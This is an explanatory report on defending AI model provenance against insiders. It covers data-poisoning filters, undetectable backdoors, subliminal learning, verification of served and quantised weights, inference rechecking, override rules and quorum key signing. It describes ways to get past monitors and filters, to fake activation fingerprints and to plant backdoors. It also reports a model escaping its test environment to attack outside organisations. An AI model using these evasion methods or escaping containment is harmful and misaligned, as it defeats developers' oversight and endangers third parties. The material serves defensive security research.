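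Souly and colleagues didn't show that a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive realistic post-training. In their tests, further training on about 100 corrective examples cut the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. But those examples targeted the behaviour they had planted, which a company wouldn't know. A recipe author who works on post-training can also add poison after most of the corrective training is over. Gibberish is a crude behaviour, and more complicated behaviour probably takes more data. The secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger diluted with ordinary conversations took about 48,000 exposures to poisoned samples.

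### What a filter lets through

If an attack needs p poisoned tokens to reach the model, and a filter removes a fraction r of the poison, the attacker has to insert

p / (1 − r)

tokens. Banerjee and Aarne apply this to a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens. They take p as about 287,000, or 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each. If the filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker has to insert 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029% of the data. At 99%, 29 million tokens are enough. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which would raise the first figure to 420 million.

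Banerjee and Aarne assume in their calculation that the filter never removes clean data. If it removed 1% of the clean data, the company would lose a trillion tokens, or about 3,500 for every token of poison, and staff would soon want to loosen the filter.

To get 250 documents past the 99.9% filter, an outsider must place 250,000. The filter is much less effective against an insider who can run it, because the insider can test each document first and submit only those that pass. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues tested a similar approach at Anthropic in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026). They instructed a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to those the company uses in production. Given enough attempts, it succeeded. The monitor is one of several defences, and nobody deployed the resulting models.

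An AI agent with staff-level access could practise getting past the filter many times. The company can limit this by running the filter as a service that logs every submission, so that practising leaves a trace. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the filter's stages among separate teams so that few people understand the whole. They acknowledge that this slows the work, may make the filters worse, and concentrates knowledge in the few people who see everything.

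The filter is also part of the recipe. Recording its hash stops someone from replacing it after approval, but an insider can weaken it earlier by corrupting the data used to develop it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known malicious samples to check that the filter catches them. This works only if the people who build the filter don't know which samples the testers will use.

Checking each dataset separately can miss a danger that arises only when the datasets are combined. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor once someone adds clean, contrasting data. Their language-model experiments used small models, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown. A safety team should still test the mixture the run will use, and retest it if anyone adds data late, even if the addition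 looks harmless.

### Code, compilers and scorers

Code is easier to review than trillions of tokens, but reviewers still miss things in it. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) summarises an experiment with 11 sabotaged codebases from AI safety research. The best AI auditor had an AUROC of 0.77, meaning that, given one sabotaged and one clean codebase, it would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People with AI assistance did slightly worse. Training code may be easier or harder to audit than research code, but a company shouldn't assume that its reviewers would do much better.

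A compiler turns source code into the instructions that a processor runs, so a malicious compiler can add instructions that reviewers won't find in the source. An enclave would correctly report the hash of the altered program, and a replay that used the same compiler would reproduce the alteration. A verifier could replay the segment with an independent compiler, but even two untampered compilers may add numbers in different orders, so a mismatch wouldn't prove sabotage. A cryptographic proof would expose the change if its equations came directly from the approved algorithm.

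In reinforcement learning, the scorer may be a trained model, called a reward model. Souly and colleagues cite earlier research on planting backdoors by poisoning the human preferences it learns from. A reward model therefore needs its own approved recipe and record. Otherwise, the main run's record will contain the hash of a scorer whose training nobody can verify.

Anthropic's faulty scorer for Claude Mythos Preview shows that such errors can go unnoticed even when nobody is hiding them. Someone who introduced a fault like this on purpose could plausibly call it an accident, because an accurate record would show who wrote the code but not whether they intended the fault.

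### Older models that write training data

Companies increasingly train new models on text that older models wrote. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty to its successors this way. Reading the text may not reveal the loyalty, because a model can pass a trait to another model trained on its data even when the data is unrelated to the trait. This effect, called subliminal learning, depends on both models coming from the same base model, which is common when a company builds each model from its predecessors.

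Banerjee and Aarne also cite a type of backdoor that a model acquires by generalising from its training data, so neither the trigger nor the resulting behaviour has to appear in any example. They know of no technique for detecting such backdoors, nor any for detecting subliminal learning or Phantom Transfer, the attack that got past a fully informed language model judge.

The provenance record can still show where the text came from. If model C was trained on text generated by model B, and B on text generated by model A, then C's record should list B's hash as an input and lead back to A. A company that records the input only as "approved synthetic dataset" loses this history. The chain also ends at any model trained before the company started keeping records, and for most developers these probably include several models that still generate training data.

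An insider with access to a half-trained model might be able to tailor harmless-looking data to it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author calls a rough research note, suggests that companies add data generated midway through training only after tracing and vetting its source. This precaution is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates data throughout the run.

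### Backdoors that inspection can't find

How a model was made matters largely because inspecting the finished model may miss a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical inspection can find the backdoors in some classifiers. Classifiers sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications into approvals and rejections. The attacker can use a secret key to change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer.

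One construction works on any classifier. It adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature and, if so, changes the answer. Nobody without the key can produce a valid signature, so a tester who can only submit inputs will not find one on which the altered and original models differ. This guarantee assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An inspector with the weights might notice the extra component, and if an administrator added it after training, a replay or proof of the training run would expose it.

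Their other construction hides a backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and training data. It applies to a simple type of model known as random Fourier features, which classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Training sets the w's but leaves each gᵢ, a list of random numbers, fixed. The attacker chooses these lists so that, for a secret vector k, the fractional part of every gᵢ·k is close to a half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of the total and flips the answer.

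Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, no efficient test can tell these lists from properly random ones. Similar problems underlie cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. They also built a backdoor of this kind for a network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

In this construction, the attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The resulting model would therefore pass a proof of training that takes the starting weights as given. Publishing the random numbers wouldn't expose the tampering, because they look genuine, so the company has to control how they are generated.

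Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to ensure that the random numbers used in training are drawn properly. The verifier can supply them, the trainer can prove that they were drawn properly, or several servers can generate them together, provided at least one is honest. Inside a company, the training team and the safety team could each log the hash of a secret number, then reveal both numbers and combine them into a seed for a standard random number generator. Neither team could control the seed alone, but the team that reveals its number last could refuse to do so if it disliked the result, so the log should also include abandoned attempts.

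These results don't show that anyone can hide such a backdoor in a large language model. Training a language model changes all its weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the random numbers would survive such training. They did show that further training may not remove a signature-based backdoor, because they can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves unchanged.

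They also say that verifying the computation is enough only if the trainer supplies only computing power. The problem is considerably harder when the trainer also supplies the expertise, as a recipe author does. For a language model, then, the theorems are mainly a reason not to rely on inspection alone. A company can't assume that a good enough tool would find every backdoor, so it still needs evidence of how it made the model.

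### What poisoned data can't hide

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an insider who can use only poisoned data is in a weaker position. A backdoor's trigger rule determines which inputs activate it. If an attacker can install the rule by training a model on 10,000 examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, a defender with 10,000 similar examples can run the same training and get a model that follows the rule. The attacker can't use poisoned data to install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, as a cryptographic rule with a secret key should be.

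Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs included lists of 16 numbers, each from 0 to 1,023. Under one rule, the backdoor activated if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. Under a harder rule that combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

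The argument assumes that the defender has representative examples of the trigger, and getting them may be the hardest part. Kaneko also tested backdoors that activate only when several phrases appear together. The defender could recover rules with up to eight phrases using labels from an existing trigger-finding tool, but with ten phrases most attempts failed to reach 95% accuracy. The result also doesn't cover poisoned data whose inputs the attacker tailored to a secret key, or backdoors that rely on outside services.

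Kaneko notes that every known cryptographic backdoor enters the model by some route other than the labels of poisoned data, such as direct changes to the weights or tampering with the random numbers. Replay can expose changes to the weights, and a jointly generated seed prevents tampering with the random numbers. An insider could also write a signature check into the approved code, but reviewers could see it. So an attested run leaves the insider mostly with poisoned data, and nobody has demonstrated a cryptographically protected backdoor that works that way. The insider may still escape detection, but can't count on doing so forever.

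### What the record is worth against a careful author

Forethought compares companies by their protections. In its "Plan C", which it suspects describes frontier developers today, companies audit the trained model but don't reliably stop someone from swapping it afterwards. "Plan B" also prevents swaps, but Forethought thinks it will eventually be too weak by itself. "Plan A" adds a tamper-proof record of all the training data, which Forethought expects to give defenders a strong advantage.

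Suppose a careful insider adds 250 poisoned records to the 80 million in the example run, and that 250 are still enough to poison a model with 70 billion parameters. A reviewer who reads 10,000 records at random has about a 3% chance of seeing at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 960,000 records.

A language model could read all 80 million records, which is too many for people to read. Reading a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it, so a 7-billion-parameter model could read them all with about 3% of the computation used in the training run. Recognising the poison is harder, because a careful author will already have tested it against whatever tools the company uses.

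If the poison passes review, the record becomes useful later. Souly and colleagues point out that defenders can examine the data and model after the attacker has chosen the poison. A new audit tool might find the trigger two years after training. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, a text search of the stored dataset would then find all 250 poisoned examples.

If the backdoor persists once it appears, auditors can also use the 200 saved states to search the run by halves, as they would to locate a replay mismatch. Eight tests identify the segment where the behaviour appears, which narrows 80 million records to 400,000. This works well if the poison is concentrated in one place. But if the attacker spread 250 poisoned records evenly over the run, each segment contains only one or two, and the behaviour appears only after enough of them have accumulated. For a small fine-tune, auditors could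 instead retrain without a suspect dataset and see whether the backdoor disappears.

Finding the poisoned records may not reveal who planted them. A careful attacker would rather put the poison on a public website and wait for the company to collect it than submit it under their own name. Banerjee and Aarne describe how, in 2025, the security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek trained on, which let users bypass the safety guardrails of its R1 model. An insider who knows what the filters miss could do the same. The company's record would contain the web address and collection date, and investigators would have to work out who planted the text from website accounts and logs of who had used the filter.

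The record is more reliable for tracing which other models are affected. It can list every model that started from the compromised one or was trained on its text, so the company knows what to withdraw or retrain. Without this list, the company might have to suspect every model it has trained since. It should keep the data and saved states, not just their hashes, for as long as any descendant of the model is in use, because auditors can't search deleted data or run new tests on deleted weights.

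If a backdoor's author needs it to work only once, soon after the model is deployed, an audit two years later will come too late to prevent the harm.

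## Is the model being served the one that was attested?

The evidence about training ends with the hash of the final checkpoint, which is a 140-gigabyte file in the example run. Users will probably never get an answer from that exact file. Engineers change it several times before it reaches a live server, which then combines it with other components that also affect the answers.

### From checkpoint to server

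Suppose the company fine-tunes the model with LoRA, which trains two small tables of numbers, A and B, for a large table of weights W. To merge the result into the model, an engineer computes

W′ = W + BA

and saves the new weights. The engineer then quantises them, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 so that the model costs less to run. The serving software splits the smaller file across several GPUs. It may also load an adapter (extra weights that stay separate from the main model) and put a system prompt in front of every conversation. Finally, a router picks which of several models answers each request.

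| Step | Effect on the weights file | What the attestation should list |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | New file, new hash | Every model or adapter merged, the formula, the result |
| Quantisation | New file, new hash | Source weights, settings, calibration data, software build, the result |
| Splitting across GPUs | Several files, each with its own hash | The whole file, the layout, every piece |
| Adapter | None | The adapter's hash and its own training record |
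| System prompt | None | The prompt's hash and its approval |
| Routing | None | The routing rules and the record of every model they can choose |

After the first three steps, the hash from training doesn't match anything on the server. The last three change the model's answers without changing its weights, as the edits to Grok's prompt did.

A verifier can easily check merging and splitting by repeating the arithmetic on another machine and comparing hashes. For the other components, the company can sign a serving manifest, a list of everything the server should load. The list needs to be long because, as *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes, a provider could also cut a model's reasoning budget, drop the earlier part of a conversation, or return a cached answer to a similar question. The company should also log which manifest was used for each response. Otherwise an insider could send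 one customer's requests to a different approved model, and nobody could tell afterwards.

### Re-deriving a quantised model

A quantiser divides the weights into blocks and stores a short code for each weight and a scale for each block. Each weight is roughly its code times its block's scale. The quantiser often chooses the scales using calibration data, which shows which weights matter most. Because this calculation involves rounding, two machines that both run the quantiser correctly can pick slightly different scales and produce files with different hashes.

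A signature on the quantised file shows who signed it, but not that it came from the attested weights. To show that, someone has to quantise the weights again and get the same file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded model repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to reproduce the file. The format has no field for the software build, so no publisher could have met that standard with the file alone.

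The files were often reproducible, but the published information was not always enough. For four repositories, it reproduced none of the main 4-bit files. When Liu and Tsai added a compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each table of weights, seven of eight quantised files matched exactly on ordinary Intel-type processors. One compiler setting also made the output identical on every platform they tested, and raised perplexity by only 0.06%.

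Public repositories are a poor guide to practice inside a large developer, which controls its own quantiser and may use other formats. Such a company can close the gap mostly through record-keeping. It can record the source weights, settings, calibration data, software build and tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens), then have a second team repeat the quantisation. The company could instead quantise inside an enclave, which PAL\*M, by Chantasantitam and colleagues, also covers. This doesn't require repeatable arithmetic, but it brings back the problem of physical access.

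Accepting a near match is risky. In Liu and Tsai's tests, scattered changes to about 0.2% of the weights, or about 140 million weights in a 70-billion-parameter model, could pass as legitimate differences between builds. Their statistical test also failed to detect a targeted edit to the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers.

An exact match doesn't prove that quantisation was harmless. Attackers can craft full-precision weights that behave well until someone quantises them, and quantising them correctly will produce the harmful version every time. The safety team should therefore test the quantised model that users will get, with its adapters and prompt, as well as the checkpoint from training.

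### Refusing to start an unrecorded model

These records protect users only if a server refuses to run a model without them. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes such a check for ordinary software. Borg is the system that runs jobs on Google's clusters, and the check aims to stop any employee acting alone from putting unreviewed code where it can reach user data. It works as follows:

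1. The owners of a service write a policy stating which code and settings may run under the service's identity. Changing the policy is itself a code change that needs review.
2. When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy. By default, the code must come from Google's source repository and an approved build system, and the settings need the same review as code.
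3. If the job passes, the controller issues a cryptographic credential, which the job uses to identify itself to other services. If it fails, Borg doesn't start it, even if the person submitting it has permission to deploy.
4. At least once a day, a separate process checks running jobs against the current policy and notifies the service's owners of any that no longer comply.

An AI developer could add the serving manifest to the policy. The loading program would hash the weights as it reads them and stop if the hash didn't match. It has to hash the same bytes that it sends to the GPUs, because an administrator could otherwise change the file between the check and the load. Treating the system prompt as a setting would also require review of every edit to it.

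Google has worked on extending the system to models. In *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) said the company was starting to sign records linking each model to the service account that trained it, so that an insider couldn't overwrite weights undetected. They found the stricter SLSA levels hard to reach for training and noted that engineers can feed new data or code into a run already in progress.

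*How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that Google at first logged violations for a while before blocking any, and found its operations team spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now usually starts blocking after only a brief test of the rules.

### Who can override the check

Outages sometimes force staff to run code that nobody has reviewed, so Borg has an emergency override. Google says only the employees responsible for running a service, typically its reliability engineers, can deploy jobs under that service's identity. Whoever uses the override must write a justification, which the system logs with a snapshot of the code. The system also alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google's description doesn't mention a second approver.

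One engineer can therefore apparently start unreviewed code and explain it to colleagues afterwards. That may be reasonable when a search engine is down. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* describes a similar override in the version Google sells to customers. Using that override creates an audit log entry even when the software would have passed the check.

An outage rarely calls for new weights, so a company serving a language model can adopt a stricter rule. The engineer on duty could be allowed to return to any earlier model with a valid manifest, which would deal with most emergencies. Loading anything else would require a second person from another team. The override should also expire after a few hours, because Borg's daily check only sends a notice, and the insider may be on the team that receives it.

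There are other ways around the check besides the override. Google lets some services opt out of blocking if they give a justification. An administrator who controls the checking system could switch it off, and an administrator of the serving machine could wait for the approved model to start, then change its weights in memory.

### Rehashing weights in memory

A program can look for such a change by reading the weights back from the GPUs and hashing them again. If the example model runs unquantised on eight GPUs, each holds 17.5 gigabytes. Eight processor cores, each hashing a gigabyte a second, would finish in under 20 seconds, so a company could do this every hour using little processor time.

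Serving software often rearranges weights as it loads them, so the hash of the weights in memory may not match the hash of the file. The company therefore needs reference hashes for each layout, made by loading the attested file on a separate machine.

A bigger weakness is that the hashing program runs on the suspect's machine. An administrator could keep a clean copy of the weights in ordinary memory and have the program hash that copy while the GPUs use altered weights. Running the program and the model together in an enclave would prevent this, unless someone attacks the hardware. Without an enclave, rehashing is mainly useful against mistakes and insiders who can change the weights but not the program.

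### Recomputing what the model said

A better test checks whether the approved model would have given the same answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a gateway between users and the model that logs every input and output, along with the model version, code version and random seed. An isolated server reruns a random sample of the inputs, and the security team investigates large differences from the logged outputs. The design assumes that the server runs the check as specified, that nobody can edit the log, and that an attacker can't predict which responses the server will check.

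The seed matters because models choose their words partly at random. Many servers use a method in which the model gives each possible next token i a score ℓᵢ, the software adds a random number gᵢ multiplied by a temperature T, and the highest total wins:

token = argmaxᵢ (ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ)

A verifier who has the seed can recreate the random numbers and predict the token. The gateway should choose the seeds, since an insider who controlled them could try many until one produced the answer they wanted.

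Rounding can still make the prediction wrong, so *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) measures how far the served token's score falls below the predicted token's. If the predicted token scores 7.31 and the served token scores 7.30, rounding probably explains the mismatch, but a gap of 3 needs another explanation. The verifier processes the finished response in one pass, which is usually three to five times as fast per token as generating it. In a second version, the server also saves fingerprints of the model's activations.

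Mismatches are common even when responses are honest. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, reran honest responses from four models and found mismatches in 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens, with at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of responses. A fixed alarm based on the work of Rinberg and colleagues went off for nearly every series of 250 honest responses.

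They propose a running score instead. A response counts as suspicious if it contains a mismatch with a wide enough gap. Suppose honest responses are suspicious at most 10% of the time. At the setting that changes the score most per response, a suspicious response multiplies it by 5.5 and an ordinary one halves it. The score starts at 1 and the alarm sounds at 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1% however long the monitor runs, provided the prompts and serving software still resemble those used to calibrate it.

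*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows how to avoid mismatches that occur even when the company is serving the attested model. Two widely used serving programs gave identical results on the same type of GPU when Cankaya fixed the exact weights, the software versions, the division of work and the number of requests processed together. Only the number of requests varies while a service runs, so the server has to log one extra integer per step. Some quantised models still gave different results because their software adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

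| Method | What it detected | False alarms | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues, tokens only | 4-bit weights within 300 tokens; subtler precision changes within 1,000 to 5,000 | 1% per test | None for the server; one pass per checked response |
| Karvonen and colleagues, with fingerprints | 4-bit weights within 2 tokens | 1% per test | Up to about 7 bytes per token in their tests |
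| Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues | Data hidden in token choices, after a median of 6 to 14 responses; missed some subtler versions | Under 1% over the whole monitoring period | One pass per checked response |
| Cankaya | By calculation, a 96% chance of catching 0.1% false records with 3,200 samples | None if the records are complete | One integer per step; recomputing the samples |

Rinberg and colleagues estimate that their check would slow the theft of weights through a model's answers at least 200-fold. They report a false-positive rate below 1% in the abstract and of 0.01% in the main text.

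None of these experiments tested backdoored weights. Karvonen and colleagues looked for wrong settings, such as reduced precision, and the two studies of theft looked for hidden data. Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models stayed very close to the original in ordinary conversation, so a comparison that allows for rounding might need a great many tokens to detect one. On one model, Karvonen and colleagues already had trouble detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the verifier had different GPUs.

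Exact recomputation with fingerprints would almost certainly expose a swapped model from one response, because different weights produce different activations. But an insider who controls the server could generate the answer with the altered model, then run the approved model over the same text to get the right fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues raise this objection to all fingerprints, including those of *TOPLOC* (2025), an earlier system that detected every changed model, prompt or precision in its own tests. They also found *TOPLOC*'s fixed threshold unreliable for detecting quantisation.

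The token check still works against that insider. If every token matches what the approved model would have generated with that seed, it hardly matters which weights produced the response. The check exposes an altered model only when its output differs from the approved model's and the verifier happens to check that response.

That makes rare backdoors hard to catch. For the 70-billion-parameter model, rerunning 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each would take under two hours on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. If the altered model misbehaves in one response in a million, this sample has a 0.3% chance of including a bad one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3 million requests, or 73 days on that GPU. A large company could do this, but sampling is unlikely to catch a backdoor that activates only once.

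### When the verifier can't see the weights

Customers have a harder time detecting a substituted model than an internal auditor does. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that users have no robust software method for doing so if the provider is determined to hide the substitution. An auditor with a reference copy can compare its token probabilities with those of the served model, and this comparison reveals even small version changes.

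Cryptographic proofs would let customers check that the model being served is the attested one without seeing its weights. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving a 7-billion-parameter model's computation took one system 249 to 341 times as long as running it. Newer systems are faster. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, at most one-fortieth of what the earlier system needed on an older GPU. At that rate, a 6,000-token request to a 70-billion-parameter model would take three to five minutes to prove, but Sable's proofs don't hide the weights.

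*IMMACULATE* (2026) limits overhead by auditing fewer than one request in 100,000. The audited computation runs 400 to 900 times slower than normal, but the service loses less than 1% of its throughput. Song also proves only random samples of the computation. Under his default settings, a provider could replace almost half the tokens in every response and still pass. That gap is tolerable for catching a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, but it makes the check useless against an insider who wants to change one sentence.

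### Models that only staff use

A company's staff may use a model for months before the public does, and some models are never released. Altering an internal model can do more damage than altering a public chatbot, because internal models help train and monitor later models.

Google's published rules don't guarantee internal models the same protection. Google requires its check for services that handle user data or other sensitive information, but lets development and testing jobs without access to such information run with fewer controls. It also says that reviewing code before deployment doesn't suit machine-learning code, which is developed iteratively, so it uses "alternative controls" that it doesn't describe. Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote that signing would let Google verify all of its models, which should include internal ones, but in April 2024 this was still a plan.

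Other published commitments cover only part of the problem. Anthropic plans to keep central records of how it makes models, and its prototype output check runs on live traffic. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to check which weights an internal service is running.

A practical reason for looser rules is that researchers may load dozens of experimental checkpoints in a day, and waiting for approval each time would slow them badly. But recording a checkpoint's origin doesn't require approval. If the training platform signs every checkpoint automatically, an internal server can refuse unsigned weights without delaying anyone.

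Approval requirements could then depend on what the model can access, as they already do in Google's rules for software. A checkpoint answering test questions on an isolated machine needs only its record of origin. A checkpoint that can edit training code, write training data or start jobs should go through the same admission check as a public model, including the limits on overrides.

The company could also recheck a much larger share of such a model's outputs. Cankaya cites an average request of about 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 response tokens. If writing a token takes three to five times as much computing as reading one, rechecking every response would take roughly 70% to 85% of the computing used to serve them. That is too much for a public service with a billion users, but a company might accept it for the few internal agents that can change its next model.

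## Who should hold the keys and check the evidence?

Every method of checking a model ends with someone reading a result and deciding what to do. Suppose the safety team replays segment 121 of the example run and the hashes don't match. If the head of training also manages the safety team, they can overrule the team and release the model, or postpone the investigation until after the launch. They can also decide that exact matching was too strict and accept a difference of 1%, in which case the record will show that the segment passed.

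A change to the test is the hardest of these to spot later, so the company should log what counts as a failure, along with the recipe, before the run. The log should also name who decides what happens after a failure and set a deadline for the decision. These rules help less if the person who decides can fire the people who found the problem.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's handling of staff warnings in 2026 shows that a company can put a release date ahead of an internal check. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story from September, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the July break-ins, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The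 employees said the company added no security measures.

A fuller Chinese account of the story, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), includes a reply from OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri. He said the company takes safety reports seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He also acknowledged that it needed to improve its security practices faster, and said it had slowed some of its AI development.

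Going to the board may not be enough either. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said staff had raised security concerns with senior leaders and directors since before late 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI told the outlet that it invests heavily in protection against insiders and other attackers. Two people familiar with the matter said the company had recently put a senior executive in charge of securing its internal systems.

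Employees who check their employer can also lose their jobs. *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the three had accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. OpenAI said it dismissed them for a breach of trust over their handling of sensitive information. Even if OpenAI's account is right, colleagues who find a mismatched hash may now be more careful about whom they tell.

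None of these disputes was about a model's origin. Internal objections do sometimes work. In late September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns, 凤凰网 reports. But the July attack had become public by then, so ignoring the researchers would have hurt the company much more than before.

### Four possible verifiers

A company could have its safety team, its internal auditors, a board committee or an outside auditor check the evidence. The table describes how these groups usually work, though a company can change much of this by contract or policy.

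| Verifier | Access | Skill | Independence | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Code, data, weights and often the cluster | High | Low; shares managers with the people it checks | Usually advises only |
| Internal audit | Records and staff, on request | Good with records and controls, weaker on training | Moderate; often reports to the board, but executives may influence its budget | Reports problems |
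| Board committee | Can demand anything, but relies on staff to supply it | Low without its own advisers | Good if its members are neither executives nor close to them | High; can block a release or remove the chief executive |
| Outside auditor | Whatever its contract allows | Varies; few firms can replay a large run | Good, unless it depends on the company for much of its income | Can refuse to sign its report |

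The company should divide the work, because the safety team is best placed to find a problem and the board committee to act on it. The outside auditor can choose segments at random for the safety team to replay, then watch the comparison. Internal audit can confirm that every released model has a complete record. The board committee should appoint the auditor, set its fee, and receive its results at the same time as management, so that nobody can soften them first.

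The same principle, separation of duties, also applies at lower levels. Whoever writes a training recipe shouldn't approve it, and whoever administers the training cluster shouldn't administer the machines that replay the run. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring several people to approve each release and any change to datasets or data filters. They also want someone independent to confirm that the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint, and a log of who approved the model, what tests it went through and how it should behave.

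Outside testers don't always provide an independent check. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would work with its own teams to look for weaknesses in its systems, using OpenAI's models. This work could find flaws that an insider might exploit. But the announcement describes testers invited by the company, not an auditor who can delay a release. Testers who suspect that a company's models have hidden loyalties should also probably use another developer's models for their work.

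### How a quorum signs

A company can enforce its approval rule by configuring its servers to load a model only if at least k of n keyholders have signed its serving manifest. In the simplest version, five people each have an ordinary signing key on a separate device, and the server checks for three valid signatures.

Alternatively, the five can share one key, using a method called Shamir secret sharing. Suppose the secret key is 7. Someone picks a random curve that passes through 7 at x = 0, such as

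f(x) = 7 + 2x + x²

and gives the five keyholders its values at x = 1 to 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Three points fix a curve of this kind, so any three people can recover the key. The first three would calculate

3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7

Two people together learn nothing about the key, because for any key they guess, some curve passes through it and both of their points. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainders after dividing by a large prime.

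Recovering the key on one computer would let that computer's administrator copy it. In some signature schemes, the keyholders can avoid this. If h is a number derived from the manifest and the full signature is h⁷, the first three keyholders send h¹⁰, h¹⁵ and h²², and anyone can combine them:

(h¹⁰)³ × (h¹⁵)⁻³ × h²² = h⁷

The person who picked the curve still knows the key. To prevent that, each keyholder can pick a random curve and give every keyholder one point on it. Each keyholder then adds up the points they received to get a share of a key that nobody has seen.

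For an internal release, five ordinary keys are probably better than one shared key, because investigators can see from the separate signatures exactly who approved a bad model. A signature from a shared key usually looks the same whichever three people made it.

A quorum also needs keyholders who know what they are signing. If all five approve whatever hash an administrator's screen displays, the administrator controls the release. Each keyholder should get the verifier's report directly and compare the hashes on a device that the administrator doesn't manage.

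### The odds against five keyholders

Suppose each of five keyholders is corrupt with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. An attacker can defeat a three-of-five rule if at least three are corrupt, which has a probability of

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

With a single keyholder, the chance that corruption could force a release would be 5%. Requiring four of five keyholders to approve would cut it to 0.003%, but any two corrupt keyholders could then block every release, and the chance of having at least two is 2.3%. Requiring three of five is a reasonable compromise because it takes three people either to force a release or to block one.

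This calculation fails if one executive appoints all five and decides whether they keep their jobs. Suppose the executive is also corrupt with a probability of 5%, and can make any appointee sign. The chance of defeat is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0012 ≈ 5.1%

which is slightly worse than having one keyholder and no executive above them. Even if each appointee has a 50% chance of refusing the order, the figure falls only to 2.6%. Adding more appointees hardly helps, because the executive's own 5% makes up nearly all of the risk.

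Limiting how many keyholders one person controls helps much more. The next table assumes that a corrupt executive's appointees always obey the executive and that the other keyholders remain independent.

| Keyholders the executive controls, out of five | Chance of defeating a three-of-five rule |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12% |
| One | 0.18% |
| Two | 0.82% |
| Three or more | 5.1% |

A company could give two keys to employees, one to a director who isn't an executive, and two to people from separate outside organisations. The two outsiders may still not be independent of each other. If both are consultants hoping for the company's next contract, they have the same reason to go along with what it wants.

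A foreign government can also create a link between keyholders by approaching several of them. In October 2026, US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne reports that, according to a court filing, he had used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. An employee with similar access could tell a foreign service who holds the keys and where they will be, though this charge does not involve altering a model. The company should keep the keyholders' names from most staff and give keyholders a way to report an approach to someone outside the company.

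### The internet's key ceremonies

An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names, has for years used a quorum, with outsiders present, to manage the root key of the domain name system. This system translates names such as example.org into network addresses, and the root zone is the list at the top of it. Software can check signatures to make sure that nobody has changed the data in transit, and the chain of signatures starts with the root key.

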